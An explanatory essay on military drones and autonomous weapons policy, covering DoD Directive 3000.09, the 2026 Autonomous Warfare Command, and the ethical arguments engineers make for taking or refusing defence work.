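### Numbers, hit rates and cost

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that Ukraine fields about 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, or nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile.

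Most of these drones are probably not autonomous weapons. A Shahed usually flies to coordinates someone entered before launch, and pilots steer most short-range attack drones. The totals show how much demand there could be for autonomy, but not how many drones choose their own targets.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper with Matt Mande, had earlier estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that manually controlled drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time, compared with 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation. The estimate is widely quoted. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the midpoints of these ranges work out to about seven manually controlled drones per hit, compared with about 1.3 drones with autonomous navigation.

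As for cost, the drone-software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. That comes to roughly $1,500 each, although it is a figure for planned deliveries and not for drones in use. Adding such a kit to a $500 drone would quadruple its price. The result at different hit rates would be:

| Drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
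|---|---|---|
| $500, no guidance kit | 15% | about $3,300 |
| $2,000, with kit | 75% | about $2,700 |
| $2,000, with kit | 30% | about $6,700 |

On these assumptions, the kit saves money only if the improvement is close to Bondar's estimate. That estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and jamming, weather and the type of target could change the result. An army might still pay for a smaller improvement to use fewer crews. A hit rate also does not show whether the drone hit the right target.

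### Swarms and uncrewed combat aircraft

Drones in a swarm exchange data and divide the work among themselves, unlike drones in a mass attack that are each flown by a separate pilot. Each drone in the swarm sends out its position and detections, and an algorithm assigns the targets, for example by giving each one to the nearest drone that still has a warhead. If the enemy shoots down one drone, another takes over its task.

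Swarms are meant to overwhelm the defences of a ship or base, which can fire at only a limited number of objects at once. Lundgren and Wood consider the technology immature, though developers report progress. The drone maker Quantum Systems, for instance, published milestones from its swarming programme in 2024.

The order given to a drone swarm determines who selects its targets. A commander might approve an attack on 20 particular vehicles and let the software decide which drone hits which vehicle, but a person has still selected the targets. If the commander approves only an area and a type of vehicle, the software selects the targets.

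Much of the engineering is getting different drones to work together. Ukraine's Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now shares live video and tracks whose drone is where. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. CSIS argues that the United States is behind partly because each drone maker supplies its own control software, such as Anduril's Lattice, and the armed services run separate projects. Building Delta from scratch was easier than building a system that must also connect decades of older American equipment.

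Uncrewed combat aircraft are larger, and most designs fly alongside piloted fighters. They can take risks that commanders would not ask of a crew. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. An aircraft without a pilot on board is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. In a December 2025 test, Boeing's Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM while an operator aboard another aircraft supervised.

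### What Directive 3000.09 requires

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, though many people believe it did. The 2023 version does not prohibit any particular type of system either, according to Lawfare. The central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for a system that nobody supervises after launch, provided that people exercised enough judgement beforehand.

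Developers must test their weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to fool the weapons. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators need clear controls and information about what the system is doing. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

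Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

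The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against objects, such as certain kinds of jamming.

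A ship's missile defence gun and a drone whose pilot chooses the target would normally be exempt from the full review, but a new loitering munition that finds its own targets would need it. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary legal and technical checks, and Pentagon guidance must require developers to document why an exemption applies.

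The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a newer requirement to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. The requirement does not cover ordinary approvals. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials reject or change a proposal.

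Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who thought the revised process was meant partly "to give a green light" to project managers by showing them how to proceed. Both assessments fit the text, which regulates development but sets no outer limit on autonomy.

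### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It specifies no change to the senior review.

The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text had become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it.

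Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, warned in a June letter that a rushed rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could endanger American troops and their allies. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his argument that if a weapon kills allied troops or civilians, the host country may close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into making such a mistake. Weaker reviews could therefore offset some of the military power expected from faster deployment.

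### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other robotic systems. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

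The Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities", which in other commands include buying equipment and training people. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons together in short cycles. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command to open. The team's leaders are Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems.

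*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the new powers by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

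The command's approved mission, despite its name, is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities", many of which could remain under remote control. The funding still suggests rapid growth. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, started with $225 million in late 2025. The request for the 2027 financial year was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

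Hegseth's short cycles may be hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive. Ukraine's experience suggests engineers may need to change a drone's software within days when the enemy finds a new way to jam or deceive it. The directive requires two new rounds of senior approval for any large enough change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets. Officials could approve a range of changes in advance, but the wider that range, the less they would know about the weapon soldiers eventually use.

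## The case for taking defence work

Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make the fullest recent case for defence work in *The Technological Republic* (2025), arguing that American software engineers owe help to the state that protects them. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, and Zamiska is the company's head of corporate affairs. Other supporters focus more on results. They expect better weapons to prevent wars, protect soldiers or spare civilians, or they would rather have careful people build the weapons than careless ones.

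### A debt to the state

Karp and Zamiska begin by arguing that the software industry owes its rise partly to the state, and especially to the armed forces. In the 1940s the US federal government began paying for research that led to new drugs, rockets, satellites and the forerunners of AI. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped make personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in today's Silicon Valley.

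Since then, they argue, able engineers have put their effort into advertising, photo-sharing apps and other consumer products that people will soon forget. Many have never met anyone who served in the military. They live under the American "security umbrella" but are "responsible for none of its costs". Karp and Zamiska also expect drone swarms and robots to dominate future battlefields, so the country's safety depends on these engineers' skills. They conclude that engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation.

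Even if engineers have an obligation to the public, that alone does not require them to build weapons. Karp and Zamiska list medicine and education among the fields that Silicon Valley neglected, so an engineer who builds software to detect cancer could claim to be meeting the obligation. Engineers also pay taxes, which fund the armed forces. To show that they should serve the public through defence work in particular, the argument needs the further premise that defence lacks skills that money alone does not attract.

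Reluctance among engineers may not be the main cause of such a shortage. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its contracting rules. Managers may be keener than their staff. Still, when Karp and Zamiska finished their book in November 2024, they thought it unclear whether the makers of large language models would allow military use at all, but eighteen months later the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks.

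Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026, and critics pointed to the company's stake in the argument. In *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto*, Gülen (2026) reports that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, sees the points as a public ideology for a firm that relies on government contracts. MacWright (2026), in a hostile review, complains that the book never admits a mistake by Palantir. Neither criticism refutes the argument, but owing a debt to a country does not oblige anyone to help with everything its government wants, and a company that sells to the government has little reason to dwell on the difference. Karp and Zamiska write that "purity comes at a cost" in reply to readers who are uneasy about mixing business with national purpose.

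### Deterrence

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, says his company is about "fostering peace". In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) argues that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win. On this view, Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed he could. A democracy can therefore prevent an attack by convincing the attacker beforehand that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

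Suppose a government values a conquest at 100, puts its chance of success at 80% and expects the war to cost it 50. Its expected gain is 80 minus 50, or 30, so it attacks. If the defender buys enough drones to cut the chance of success to 40%, the expected result is 40 minus 50, a loss of 10, and the government does not attack. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate, so a weapon that the attacker has not heard of cannot deter it. Luckey says that Anduril has a second showroom for products that only governments may see.

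Luckey's main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days and Taiwan falls within weeks. He says China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, so the Americans cannot match it ship for ship and need large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. In a second version, allied drones launch within seconds and stop the landing. China has no comparable drone swarms in that version, which makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

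Luckey also cites Ukraine, which American planners had expected to last three days and which had held out for over three years when he wrote. "Deterrence has now gone digital," he concludes. But Russia did invade, so deterrence failed in Ukraine. The war is better evidence that cheap weapons help a country resist an invasion, though seeing this may deter other governments from trying something similar.

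A more serious difficulty is that if uncrewed aircraft reduce the expected losses from war, they also do so for a democracy that is thinking of striking first, as the United States and Israel did in Iran. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay from the magazine Current Affairs, calls the division of the world into democracies and autocracies "childlike". It argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is reckless and only cooperation can make the technology safe. Rivals may also answer each new weapon with one of their own, which could leave both sides less secure.

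Luckey partly answers this. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that the United States should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store", equipping countries willing to defend themselves. Weapons in Taiwanese hands threaten China less than a larger American force would. But he did not rule out American wars fought for American interests, and a government that buys weapons for defence can later use them to attack.

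### Protection

Another argument is that military AI can keep people out of danger. Luckey says Anduril's Lattice software makes it possible to deploy "millions of weapons without risking millions of lives". A crew that sends an uncrewed vehicle ahead to look for mines can lose the vehicle and survive. Luckey also hopes automation could cut an aircraft carrier's crew from 5,000 to 120, so that far fewer sailors would be aboard if a missile hit.

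The best example is from Afghanistan in 2012, when American forces used Palantir's software to anticipate where roadside bombs might be, according to Econlib's review of Karp and Zamiska's book. Software that combines reports of past explosions can suggest which road a patrol should avoid. Taking another road harms nobody, so few people who object to military AI would object to this use.

The argument is harder to make when machines do the killing. Leaders who expect few deaths among their own soldiers may go to war more readily, while people on the other side still bear the risk. Palantir has come close to making this objection itself. In its summary of the book, quoted by Fortune (2026), it suggests replacing the volunteer military with universal national service, so that the country would go to war only "if everyone shares in the risk". By that reasoning, weapons that remove the risk should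 make citizens less careful about going to war.

Supporters can reply that nobody should leave soldiers in more danger to discourage politicians from going to war. Legislatures and voters have other ways to stop a war, and soldiers don't choose where the government sends them. Luckey calls it a "betrayal" to deny them technology that would make them safer. That argument is persuasive about soldiers already deployed, but less so about whether the government would have deployed them, or launched the strikes, without the technology.

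### Precision

Supporters also argue that better software can prevent mistaken killings. Asked about autonomous weapons, Luckey said there was no "moral high ground" in refusing AI if the result was a mine that could not tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. An ordinary anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough. One with sensors and a classifier could let the bus pass, so the software would make the mine more discriminating, even though it would also be more autonomous.

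The mine is a good example because it would replace such a crude weapon. But the comparison holds only if the army would otherwise have laid the crude mine. If engineers make mines that seem safe enough to lay near a bus route, an army may lay them where it would previously have laid none, and each mistake then kills people who would otherwise have lived.

Classifiers also make mistakes. Luckey responds with the example of a destroyer, which gives off heat and radio signals and leaves a particular wake. He says he would bet his life that his software could tell one from a fishing boat. He adds that engineers can build AI for weapons that responds in the same way every time. But a destroyer is easy to identify, while a pickup truck looks much the same whether it carries fighters or farmers. Software that responds the same way every time will also repeat its errors. Examples like these cannot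 settle whether AI-assisted targeting has spared civilians in practice, which requires evidence from wars.

"Don't trust me," Luckey told the Hoover Institution, pointing out that he makes billions from arms sales. He suggested asking the people who will use the weapons, and mentioned an experimental Air Force unit that flies Anduril's uncrewed FQ-44 fighter. The unit's members know the aircraft's faults better than most critics do, but they work for the customer and have careers to protect, so their opinion cannot replace independent tests.

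### Better hands

Palantir says in its summary that someone will build AI weapons, and that the question is who and why. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, quotes the company's warning that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". This reasoning is close to the deterrence argument when applied to whole countries, but for an individual engineer the claim is that a careful person will build a safer system than whoever would otherwise have the job.

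Reporting has linked the strike on the school in Minab to an outdated record. Such an engineer could make targeting software show when someone last verified each building and hold back old entries until someone checks them again, the kind of details that a rushed or indifferent programmer leaves out. Nobody can say whether that would have saved the school, because the staff would still have had to notice and act.

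However, the engineer does not control the finished system. A commander can switch off a warning that slows the work down, and a more reliable weapon is also more useful to a government with bad aims. Anthropic argues that authoritarian repression has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove that dependence. The same would be true in a democracy whose leaders turned against its institutions, and the engineers' good intentions would not stop them.

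Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to address this danger with an exception. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he supports using AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His worries include mass surveillance and swarms of fully autonomous weapons. To uphold that exception, careful builders need some power over how the customer uses their product, which skill alone does not give them. The argument also assumes that someone worse would take the job if they refused, which is not always true.

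### Why people took the work

Ukrainian engineers have the simplest reason to take defence work, because Russian drones attack the cities where some of them live. An engineer in Kyiv who refuses to build drones is still under attack, and a friend or relative at the front may depend on those drones. Volunteers started the Delta battlefield map only two years after Russia first seized Ukrainian territory.

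As a teenager, Luckey worked at an Army-funded research centre on virtual-reality therapy for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. He saw technology help soldiers there, and also saw contracts that paid suppliers more for taking longer. Facebook bought his headset company, Oculus, for $2 billion and later fired him. He says it did so over a $9,000 political donation. He says he started Anduril to save taxpayers money and to move engineers out of advertising and entertainment. By May 2026 Anduril had about 7,000 employees, roughly 1,000 of them veterans.

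The work also appeals to people who like hard engineering. Luckey says that the FQ-44 first flew 556 days after Anduril signed the contract, and that employees change features while working alongside soldiers in the field. Engineers in the field quickly learn whether their product works, and some of them face real danger. Anduril sent staff to the Middle East as other people were leaving.

Pay is another reason to take defence work. Luckey told engineers in 2024 that a job at Anduril would be "professionally fulfilling, spiritually fulfilling, fiscally fulfilling", according to University of Technology Sydney's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*. In an interview with Luckey, the Hoover Institution's interviewer put Anduril's revenue at about $1 billion in 2024 and on course for about $4.3 billion in 2026, and said investors valued the company at around $60 billion.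 Early employees with shares may have done very well. But Anduril still spends everything it earns on development, so later recruits are betting that the growth continues. Advertised salaries leave out shares, so they are a poor guide to whether a defence start-up pays better than a frontier lab.

On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore in four senior executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, as it had announced in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Sankar (2025) wrote that technologists like him "need to give back". Marginal Revolution's *The Return of the American Model* (2025) quotes his account of how armed men attacked his family in Lagos when he was two. The family fled to the United States with nothing, and his father later told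 him that without that country he would be "dead in a ditch in Lagos".

Sankar came to the United States as a refugee from violence and gives that as his reason to serve. His reason is a more personal form of the debt that Karp and Zamiska describe. It also complicates Luckey's claim that a workplace like Facebook, where he said half the people were born abroad, will care less about American interests.

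Three more executives joined the Army's Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes another, Serkan Piantino, who said that people with relevant experience have "a duty to offer their service". The first four executives had advised on munitions supply data, investment in the Army's factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and for countering drones.

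The executives' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts, as The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* points out, and the commissions give the executives regular access to generals. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four would not step back from business with the Pentagon. An Army spokesperson replied that the four were not making purchasing decisions. A year later, the Army said that members had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests and that lawyers reviewed each task, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

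The two reports may describe different things, since a reserve officer could recuse himself from a matter while his company keeps selling to the Army. Stricter recusal also leaves the Army less able to use the expertise it recruited these people for. DefenseScoop quotes a description of one member who cannot deal with AI programmes in his reserve role and has helped with talent management instead.

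### From Ukraine to other wars

An engineer who arms Ukraine helps a country resist an invasion. The need is visible, and if Ukraine's defence failed, more people would live under occupation. Even here, the argument doesn't justify every weapon or strike, because the law of armed conflict binds defenders as well as attackers.

The case for preparing to defend Taiwan assumes that China may invade, that new weapons would deter it, and that the United States would reserve them for that purpose. These forecasts may be right, but they are less certain than an attack that has already happened. Defending the Iran war requires a different argument, because the United States and Israel struck first. A supporter could argue that the strikes prevented a later danger, but would need evidence about what Iran was planning.

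The protection and precision arguments apply more easily to other wars, because they concern how a war is fought. An American pilot over Iran can be killed just as a Ukrainian one can, and Iranian civilians have the same claim to be spared as any others. But a Russian engineer could use both arguments to defend building drones for the invasion of Ukraine. The arguments only establish that one weapon is better than another, so an engineer deciding whether it is right to help a particular army also needs a view about what that army is fighting for.

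American engineers can seldom make that choice war by war. Maven helped the United States pass possible targets to Ukraine in 2022, and American forces used it against Iran in 2026. Anduril had people and weapons in Ukraine in the second week of the Russian invasion, and by May 2026 it had more people in the Middle East than before the war there began. Supporters of defence work answer that elected governments, not programmers, should decide which wars to fight. That is a good reason for engineers not to set foreign policy, but it doesn't oblige them to help with a war that an elected government has chosen.

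Defence companies also do work unrelated to defence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Palantir won a $30 million contract in 2025 for ImmigrationOS, which identifies non-citizens and tracks deportations. Thirteen former employees published a letter that year criticising the company's work with the Trump administration. An engineer may support that work too, but would need reasons other than the defence of Ukraine.

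Engineers who take defence work because of Ukraine can look for a job that fits that reason more closely, such as one with a Ukrainian manufacturer or one on defences against drones. Anduril's Roadrunner interceptor, for instance, shoots down incoming drones. It could protect a power station in Kyiv, but also an air base from which bombers take off to start a war.

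## The case for refusing defence work

Engineers who refuse defence work refuse different things. Some will not work on any weapon. Others reject particular weapons, a particular war or customer, or any work whose later use they cannot control. These positions rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others. Some well-known refusers held more than one of these positions or changed their position over time.

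### All weapons work

In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge argues that designing weapons is wrong because their main purpose is to harm people. Harming people is wrong without a justification, so anyone who supplies the means to do it needs one too.

Most weapons designers would justify their work as defence or deterrence. Forge does not deny that people and states may defend themselves, and his later book, *The Morality of Weapons Research*, also does not rely on pacifist premises. But he thinks defence cannot justify weapons research, because a design outlasts the situation that prompted it and nobody can know who will use it later. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, but armies, guerrillas and child soldiers have since used it on several continents.

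Leveringhaus notes in a review that Forge's argument covers improving existing weapons as well as inventing new ones. The argument is weakest on improvements. If Ukraine may defend itself and Russian jamming stops its drones from working, someone has to redesign the drones, and a right to self-defence that forbade this would be worth little. Forge could answer that the new guidance software will outlast the war and may reach worse users. That is true, but the same software might protect people from a later invasion, and without it some Ukrainians will die now. To rule out all weapons research, Forge has to show that designers who can't foresee the results must always refuse the work, even when they can see who needs the weapon today.

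### Certain weapons

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was supposed to detect missiles in flight, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped rewrite a fighter jet's weapons software, joined an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned in June 1985.

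Parnas's reasons were technical. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explains that the programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be too short for anyone to fix errors. He concluded that nobody could ever trust the software. He added that he had no objection to weapons development in general. In an interview with Peace Magazine, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he approved of developing more precise weapons that could spare bystanders, but said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country.

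Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a wider refusal of work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1985. Those who signed their pledge promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". According to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they thought the programme dangerous and scientifically dubious, and feared that taking its money would help it win support in Congress. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In a poll of 549 physicists the same year, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. Pacifism does not explain this opposition, because more of those polled approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber.

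Simon Worden, an SDI official, replied that physicists wrongly assumed the aim was a "perfect defense". He said the programme sought a better way to deter war, and that a system stopping half the incoming warheads might still make an attacker doubt that a first strike would work. This is a good answer to someone who rejects a weapon only because it is imperfect. It is a weaker answer to Parnas, who also expected the technology to provoke the other side into building more nuclear weapons.

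Technical objections can also stop applying when the technology improves. An engineer who refuses to work on a drone because its classifier confuses tractors with tanks has to decide whether to keep refusing once the classifier can tell them apart. Parnas's point about testing would last longer, because better programming tools would not make it possible to rehearse a nuclear war.

### A war or a customer

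The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

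Rotblat objected to the bomb because the reason he had accepted for building it no longer existed. Four decades later he wrote that, "not being an absolute pacifist", he could not promise that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

Some of Rotblat's colleagues thought there was a new reason to stay, since the bomb might end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. That is a fair objection to leaving as soon as the original purpose disappears, because the new purpose may be just as good and needs its own assessment. Others told him that they were curious to see whether the theory worked, or that they feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

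Refusing a particular customer also requires knowing what the customer intends, which armed forces often keep secret. Rotblat learned of Groves's view only because he was living in the house where Groves came to dinner, and he could not take back the work he had already done.

By 1987 Parnas, too, distinguished between military customers. He told Peace Magazine that he wanted no more contracts with the US military, which he no longer saw as a force for security, but that he would consider helping smaller countries such as Canada. He agreed with Einstein that refusing weapons work could sometimes leave the world to "its worst enemies".

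### Work that others will control

In 1947, the Atlantic Monthly printed a letter in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused a request from a researcher who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. The researcher had asked for a copy of a paper that Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener had been willing to do military work then, and had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, as *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts.

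In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb gave unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that giving out scientific information was not always innocent. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He therefore did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

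The forecast about missiles was wrong. Guided missiles also shoot down bombers and other missiles, and some protect cities. An engineer who refuses work because of its likely uses may be wrong about them.

Wiener admitted that his refusal was only a formality, because the company could get the paper elsewhere. The socialist writer James M. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. A greater difficulty is that almost any research can help an army, so the principle seems to forbid most of science. Wiener (1948) came close to conceding this in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, where he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new computing and control technology, and that trying to would leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He favoured explaining it to the public and working in fields far from war, such as physiology.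 Rotblat had made a similar choice and spent the rest of his career on medical physics.

Google employees made a narrower argument in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. These networks have no connection to the internet or to Google's own systems, so Google cannot see what users ask for or what they do with the answers. The employees wanted Google to refuse the work because harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their objection applies to supplying a customer whose use of the technology the supplier can't observe, but not to general research.

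Pentagon officials reply that the military should be free to use commercial AI in any lawful way, and that its own rules already limit what it does. How convincing an engineer finds this reply depends on how much they trust the officials who interpret those rules in secret.

### How blame spreads

People who help someone else commit a wrong are complicit in it and share some of the blame. Engineers who contributed to a strike are therefore complicit only if the strike was unjustified. Their blame then depends mainly on what they knew, how much they contributed and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

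Ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have found out, including those who avoid the news so that they won't. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, knew "nothing" about the company's cloud contract with Israel when she joined in 2023 (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). That is a good excuse for joining, but it would not have excused her for staying once she knew.

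A contribution matters more if the wrong depended on it, if the engineer made it for that use, and if few decisions by other people came between it and the wrong. It need not be technical. Liguori worked on making electricity grids more efficient, but came to call this "building the nice face of the devil", because she thought it improved the reputation of a company whose other work she opposed. The physicists who refused SDI money also worried about lending the programme their good name. This kind of contribution is real but hard to measure, and an engineer who counted every benefit to an employer's reputation could hardly work for any large company.

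Someone who shares a group's purpose can be to blame for what the group does, even if their own contribution made little difference. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that each crew member in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 was accountable because each meant to play a part in the raid, even though so many aircraft took part that no single crew member much affected the number of deaths. A useful test of shared purpose is whether a helper would see their work as a failure if the wrong never happened. A getaway driver would if the robbery were called off, but someone who had sold the driver petrol would not.

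### Three engineers

Suppose that an air force bombs a farmer's truck because its software labelled the truck a missile launcher, and that three engineers wrote code the air force uses.

One engineer maintains a free library of code for analysing images. Hospitals and carmakers use it, and she knows that at least one weapons company does too. The company's targeting software needs a library like hers, but she didn't write it for that purpose, and many other people's decisions lie between her code and any bombing. She bears little or no blame. She would bear more if the company asked her for a better way to track vehicles from the air and she wrote it.

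Another engineer tunes the targeting model by setting the score above which the software reports a launcher. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 might find 30 more launchers but also mislabel 50 farm trucks. The reports go straight to an analyst's screen, and he knows what they are for. He wants the air force to hit launchers, not farmers, so his blame for this strike depends on whether he was careless. If he measured the false alarms and warned the analysts, more of the blame belongs to whoever ignored the warning. But if the war is unjust, even strikes on real launchers are part of the wrong. He then shares the war's purpose, and making the model more accurate does not excuse him.

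The third engineer maintains the payroll system. The air force could not operate for long without paying people, so in one sense her work matters more than the vision library does. But the payroll system pays medics as well as pilots and had no effect on which truck the air force bombed, so she bears almost no blame for the strike. If the whole war is unjust, she bears somewhat more because she helps keep the force running, but still much less than the engineer who tunes the targeting model.

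Engineers can have reasons to refuse a job besides blame for one strike, and the four kinds of refusal apply differently to the three engineers.

| What the engineer refuses | Vision library | Targeting model | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons work | Acceptable unless written for a weapon | Refuse | Acceptable |
| Certain weapons | Acceptable | Depends on the weapon | Acceptable |
| A war or customer | Acceptable if not made for that customer | Refuse for that customer | Refuse for that customer |
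| Work that others will control | Refuse, if anyone may use it | Refuse, if its use is secret | Acceptable, since it has few other uses |

The principle Wiener applied counts most strongly against the vision library, although its author is the least to blame for the strike. Engineers who want to avoid complicity may therefore need to turn down different jobs from those who want control over their work.

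### What professional codes ask

*Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) describes obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. These obligations can conflict, such as when an employer wants to ship a targeting tool that its engineers consider unsafe.

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, was revised in 2018 and tells members to avoid harm. Where a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible must ensure the harm is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. Members must also report risks, and may need to blow the whistle if managers do nothing. The engineers' society IEEE asks its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first.

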